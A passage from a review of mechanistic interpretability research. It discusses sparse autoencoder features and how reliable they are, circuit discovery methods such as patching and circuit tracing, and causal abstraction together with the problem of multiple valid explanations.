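where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction in the original space. If superposition is real, these directions might be the ones the model uses.

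Davies and Khakzar's main example comes from Anthropic, whose researchers trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and weakly to other famous bridges and San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it did not belong.

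*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if two features always occur together in the data, no method trained only to reconstruct the embeddings can reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, in well-edited text a singular subject nearly always comes with a singular verb, so a dictionary might well have one feature for both.

Davies and Khakzar had three doubts about this approach: how many of the millions of features are as clear as the bridge feature, whether the labels for one dictionary are useful for another, and how anyone can check that a label is right. Researchers have since tested all three.

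### How many features are interpretable

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers show a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. They then test whether the description predicts which new passages will activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for dictionaries of about 32,000 features. Half the test passages activated the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5. The descriptions scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter scored below 0.62. Far more features therefore have a rough description than a precise one.

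An average like this counts every feature equally, although some contribute much more activation than others. Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examined hundreds of dictionaries with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median dictionary, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. The features that contributed most were systematically less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. A dictionary can therefore consist mostly of clear features and still leave much of a typical embedding unclear.

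### Whether labels carry over

Researchers can use the same set of sentences labeled "singular" or "plural" to probe any model, but labels for a dictionary's features are specific to that dictionary. Davies and Khakzar worried that researchers would have to start labeling again each time they trained a new dictionary. They would have less to redo if separate training runs found the same features.

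Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and counted the pair as shared if their directions were similar enough. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of features were shared. On the larger Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 131,000 features, 30% were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of the unshared features had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single run misses features that a person would recognize. An older autoencoder design was more consistent between runs.

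The features researchers find also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether there is a single complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. When they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete.

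Larger dictionaries have a different fault, which is that they can give a combination of concepts its own feature. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The training penalty favors the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance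 in the feature directions, so the breakdown is far from exact.

Later evidence on stability is somewhat more favorable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, so some of the disagreement comes from too little training data. They also cite research which found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall within the same small regions of the space in each run. If that is right, the runs capture the same information but divide it into different features, so labels from one run still would not carry over to another.

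### Whether the interpretations are right

Davies and Khakzar pointed out that if one language model writes the labels and another grades them, their errors can compound. Turning a feature up, as with the bridge, gives better evidence of what it represents, but it raises the same questions about completeness and selectivity as causal probing does.

One way to check a test is to try it on something that should fail. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. These scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. The result doesn't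 show that normal autoencoders are no better than noise, because the partly frozen ones could still learn something through the parts that trained as usual.

The same researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of them, even though the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all common ones, so these designs are likely to miss a rare and dangerous one.

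The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionary features with plain neurons. In one task, a model answers multiple-choice science questions, and researchers look for the part of an embedding that holds the answer. They replace that part with its value from another question and check whether the model's output changes as it should. The paper reports that on Gemma 2 this worked 70% of the time, averaged over layers, when researchers selected from a sparse autoencoder's features, and 82% of the time when they selected from neurons. Distributed alignment search, which learns its own directions from examples of the property, reached 88%. On other tasks the gap between features and neurons was smaller or absent, but dictionary features had no general advantage.

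The researchers had specified these properties beforehand, so MIB doesn't test the main attraction of sparse autoencoders, which is finding unexpected ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods later improved on the benchmark's results. As with probes, more powerful methods carry a greater risk of supplying the structure they are meant to find.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more practical test of sparse autoencoders. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to detect users' harmful requests from a model's embeddings, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1 on these unfamiliar requests, although the team had expected a detector built from a few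 clear features to cope best with them. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit the training data, and those that used about 20 features fitted it but did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, so the autoencoder was losing relevant information. In March 2025 the team announced that it was making fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though an earlier update had named scaling them to larger models as one of its two main goals. The announcement was a step towards the wider change of direction described in the previous section.

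The dictionaries did help Smith and colleagues find a mistake in their own data. One of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks, and they realized that only the harmless set contained questions. A linear probe might have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that they repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against. Smith and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for exploring puzzling behavior when a researcher does not yet know what to probe for.

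## How can researchers tell which algorithm a network runs, and can the two kinds of interpretation be joined?

A complete list of what a model represents would not explain how it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Davies and Khakzar use this example to illustrate the induction circuit, one of the first circuits researchers found in a language model. The circuit consists of attention heads, the components that move information between token positions.

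In the standard account, the circuit needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position, so the position of the first "ley" records that "Durs" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Durs", the later head gives most weight to the position with that record and copies its token, "ley".

### Ablation and patching

The simplest test of this account is zero ablation, which replaces the later head's output with zeros. If the probability of "ley" drops sharply, the head was contributing something. But zero may be a value the head never normally produces. Suppose one number in its output is usually about 5 and rises to 8 when a token repeats. Setting it to 0 removes both the signal of 3 and a constant 5 that later layers may depend on for unrelated reasons. Mean ablation sets the number to its average over some reference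 texts, here 5, which removes only the signal. But the researcher has to choose the reference texts, and even an average can be a value that no real sentence produces.

In patching, the researcher saves the circuit's output from one sentence and inserts it while the model processes another. Davies and Khakzar's second sentence is "Thus, the argument must be val", which the model would normally continue with "id". If it now continues with "ley", the inserted output was enough to produce that answer. Patching is a more specific test than ablation, because damage can spoil a correct answer in many ways but is unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer. But the result doesn't show how the circuit arrived at "ley", since a head that had memorized the name "Dursley" would give the same result. The researcher therefore also needs source sentences with invented names.

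Neither method shows that a circuit is *the* mechanism behind a behavior. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful patch shows that changing certain parts is sufficient to shift the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Changing other parts might have the same effect, and the model might produce the same behavior without these parts. Ablation helps test whether a part is necessary, but networks can compensate for a disabled head, which then looks unimportant.

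### Does anyone have to know the algorithm first?

Davies and Khakzar complain that circuit researchers have to choose a smallest unit, assume that each unit has one job, need to know the algorithm beforehand and cannot rule out rival circuits. The first two complaints are hard to dispute. Because there are so many neurons, researchers often study attention heads instead and miss what the layers of neurons between them do. A head may also perform several operations. Davies and Khakzar cite evidence that disabling a random circuit sometimes has a similar effect to disabling the one researchers identified, so the effect of disabling a circuit means little unless it is compared with the effect of disabling random ones.

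Davies and Khakzar's complaint about prior knowledge, which they call pre-specification, is much weaker. They write that, to their knowledge, every circuit yet found in a real language model, meaning one not trained just for interpretability research, had required a full description of its algorithm in advance.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already automated the search without any such description. Their program takes prompts that bring out a behavior, contrasting prompts that don't, and a measure of success. One test used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. In the contrasting prompts, the first year ends in 01, so almost any two digits would give a later year.

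The program works backward from the output through the network's connections. For each connection, it substitutes the value from a contrasting prompt and measures how far the output probabilities are from the original model's. If the substitution increases that distance by less than a threshold τ, the program permanently removes the connection. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had previously found by hand. Working out what the remaining parts do is a separate, later step.

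The complaint as written is therefore wrong, but a weaker version of it is true. Someone had to pick the behavior, and the contrasting prompts already contain a guess about what matters. The results are also very sensitive to such choices. In small networks that researchers had built to run a known algorithm, the search did poorly when it substituted values from contrasting prompts, but it recovered the whole circuit when it substituted zeros, which looks worse in theory. It also tended to miss heads that work against the correct answer. Most of the tests were on behaviors that people had already explained, although the program did help outline a circuit for choosing gendered pronouns that used token positions nobody had expected.

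In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated even the choice of which behaviors to study. They built circuits from dictionary features instead of heads or neurons, and their unsupervised pipeline found thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviors. They posted the work in March 2024, five months before Davies and Khakzar's paper.

### Tracing circuits through features

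A year later, Anthropic used circuits made of features to study a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the model.

The method depends on a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder reproduces what the neurons compute from an embedding, rather than the embedding itself, so its features can take the neurons' place. Substituting these features gives the researchers a "replacement model" that is easier to read than the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded easy cases, where the original was more than 80% confident.

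To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make up the remaining difference and hold each head's attention pattern fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activation times the weight of the link between them. The result is a graph with features as its nodes. The researchers typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which loses about 20% of the behavior explained. They also group related features by hand.

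Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows one path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin", and another that goes more directly from Dallas to Austin. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their interpretation to fit the results.

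Another case is better evidence against pre-specification, because the researchers found an algorithm they hadn't expected. They asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and when the researchers changed them there, the ending changed. They found such features in about half the poems they examined. They had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then pick one that rhymed.

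Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They published selected successes, so readers can't assume these examples are typical.

The method also doesn't explain attention patterns, which the researchers hold fixed. A graph can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why a head moved it. In the Dursley example, it could show "ley" arriving from earlier in the sentence but leave out the match with "Durs", which is the central step in the induction circuit.

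In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public version of the tools for models with downloadable weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since reported replications and extensions on the website Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing* had mentioned that neurons could replace features, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses them this way. If the claim in its title holds widely, researchers could trace circuits without a replacement model, whose mechanisms may differ from the original model's.

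These graphs partly join Davies and Khakzar's two categories. Each node is something the model represents, and each link is part of an operation on it. But all the doubts about dictionary features also apply to the node labels, and a graph for one prompt is not yet an algorithm for every prompt of the same kind.

### Causal abstraction

Davies and Khakzar suggest that causal abstraction could join the two kinds of interpretation. A researcher writes a proposed algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each from earlier ones, and then proposes a mapping between those variables and parts of the network. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the corresponding part.

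Suppose a network adds three numbers, a + b + c, and the proposed algorithm first stores S = a + b and then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If a researcher runs the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but sets S to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by copying the activations that supposedly store S from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run. This is called an interchange intervention. If the network also outputs 12, it passes the test. The share of such tests it passes is its interchange-intervention accuracy.

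One test proves little, because different algorithms can produce the same output. If the part stored b + c here, its value from the second run would be 11, and the network would output 1 + 11, which is also 12. The researcher needs another pair of inputs to tell the two algorithms apart. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the output would still be 12 if the part stored S = a + b, but 15 if it stored b + c.

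The variable may also be spread over several neurons. If one neuron holds S + 2c and another holds 2S − c, copying either neuron alone changes both quantities. The researcher has to solve for S and c, replace S, and convert back, which requires only a linear mapping. For the input (1, 2, 3), the two neurons then go from 9 and 3 to 15 and 15. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a real case in which a network judged whether two pairs of objects were both matched or both mismatched. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match groups of neurons to this algorithm until they rotated the embedding space, which is a linear change.

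In 2024, Davies and Khakzar criticized this work because some of it covered only toy models and tasks, and the rest intervened in a single layer. So nobody had shown that the approach could trace a real model's operations from layer to layer.

### Too many explanations

Davies and Khakzar describe the Rashomon effect, in which several explanations fit the evidence equally well, as perhaps the greatest challenge for circuit discovery. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Davies and Khakzar cite an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which a single network seemed to run two algorithms at once, so rival explanations can sometimes both be true.

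Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how bad the problem can get. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then counted the consistent ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit. The circuits had 535.8 such interpretations on average, and 45,543 in all.

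Starting from the algorithm didn't let Méloux and colleagues settle on one explanation. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 different mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Some of these explanations differ in the algorithm itself. Others place the same algorithm in different neurons, which is a milder disagreement, but the paper counts them as incompatible too.

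A six-neuron network is far smaller than a language model, but the number of explanations rose steeply with network size, and none of the networks in their follow-up experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. But when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Language models use the same neurons for many tasks, so they may also allow fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that they do.

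Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something more general. If the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- every layer preserves all the information in the input;
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
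- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The addition example suggests why. If a layer scrambles a, b and c without losing any information, someone could still calculate a + b from the scrambled numbers. An unrestricted mapping can do that calculation, replace the result, and then set the layer to whatever state makes the later layers give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with work that the mapping did, as can also happen with an overly powerful probe.

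Sutter and colleagues also showed that a program can learn such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, which could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A perfect score therefore need not reflect anything the model learned in training.

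### Choosing between explanations

One remedy is to restrict the mappings, for instance to linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained version of a 410-million-parameter model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model encodes nonlinearly and uses in this way, although small recurrent networks do have such codes. But a researcher who allows only linear mappings is assuming that networks encode information linearly. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. The restriction also doesn't resolve the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues already used a stricter one, considering only groups of whole neurons.

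Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might not need a unique explanation, provided that their explanations let them predict and control the network's behavior. Geiger and colleagues develop a version of this view. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can match to it. But they argue that a good explanation also has to predict what the network will do in new cases, and a contrived mapping probably won't.

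There is some evidence for this. A mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. Geiger and colleagues also stress how hard the contrived mappings were to learn, but this is less convincing, because the mappings for the random language models reached 100% accuracy, even though one toy algorithm stayed near 50%.

Prediction is the best of these standards, but it doesn't remove the problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on one set of tests supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would pass those tests and fail elsewhere. They want researchers to state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used and which alternatives remain. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They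 attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims needed. They propose that authors list those assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Méloux and colleagues also favor testing an explanation against several independent criteria, since fewer alternatives would pass them all.

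Causal abstraction gives Davies and Khakzar's two kinds of interpretation a shared language, because each variable is both something the network represents and a step in an algorithm. But it doesn't specify how the network encodes that variable, and Sutter and colleagues proved that without some limit on the encoding, any algorithm can pass the test. A claim about an algorithm therefore depends on a semantic claim about what the network represents, and researchers need independent evidence for that semantic claim before a high score means much. Davies and Khakzar's complaint about single layers also still applies to the language-model experiments by Sutter and colleagues, who intervened only in the middle layer. Anthropic's graphs follow a commercial model from layer to layer but don't explain its attention patterns.
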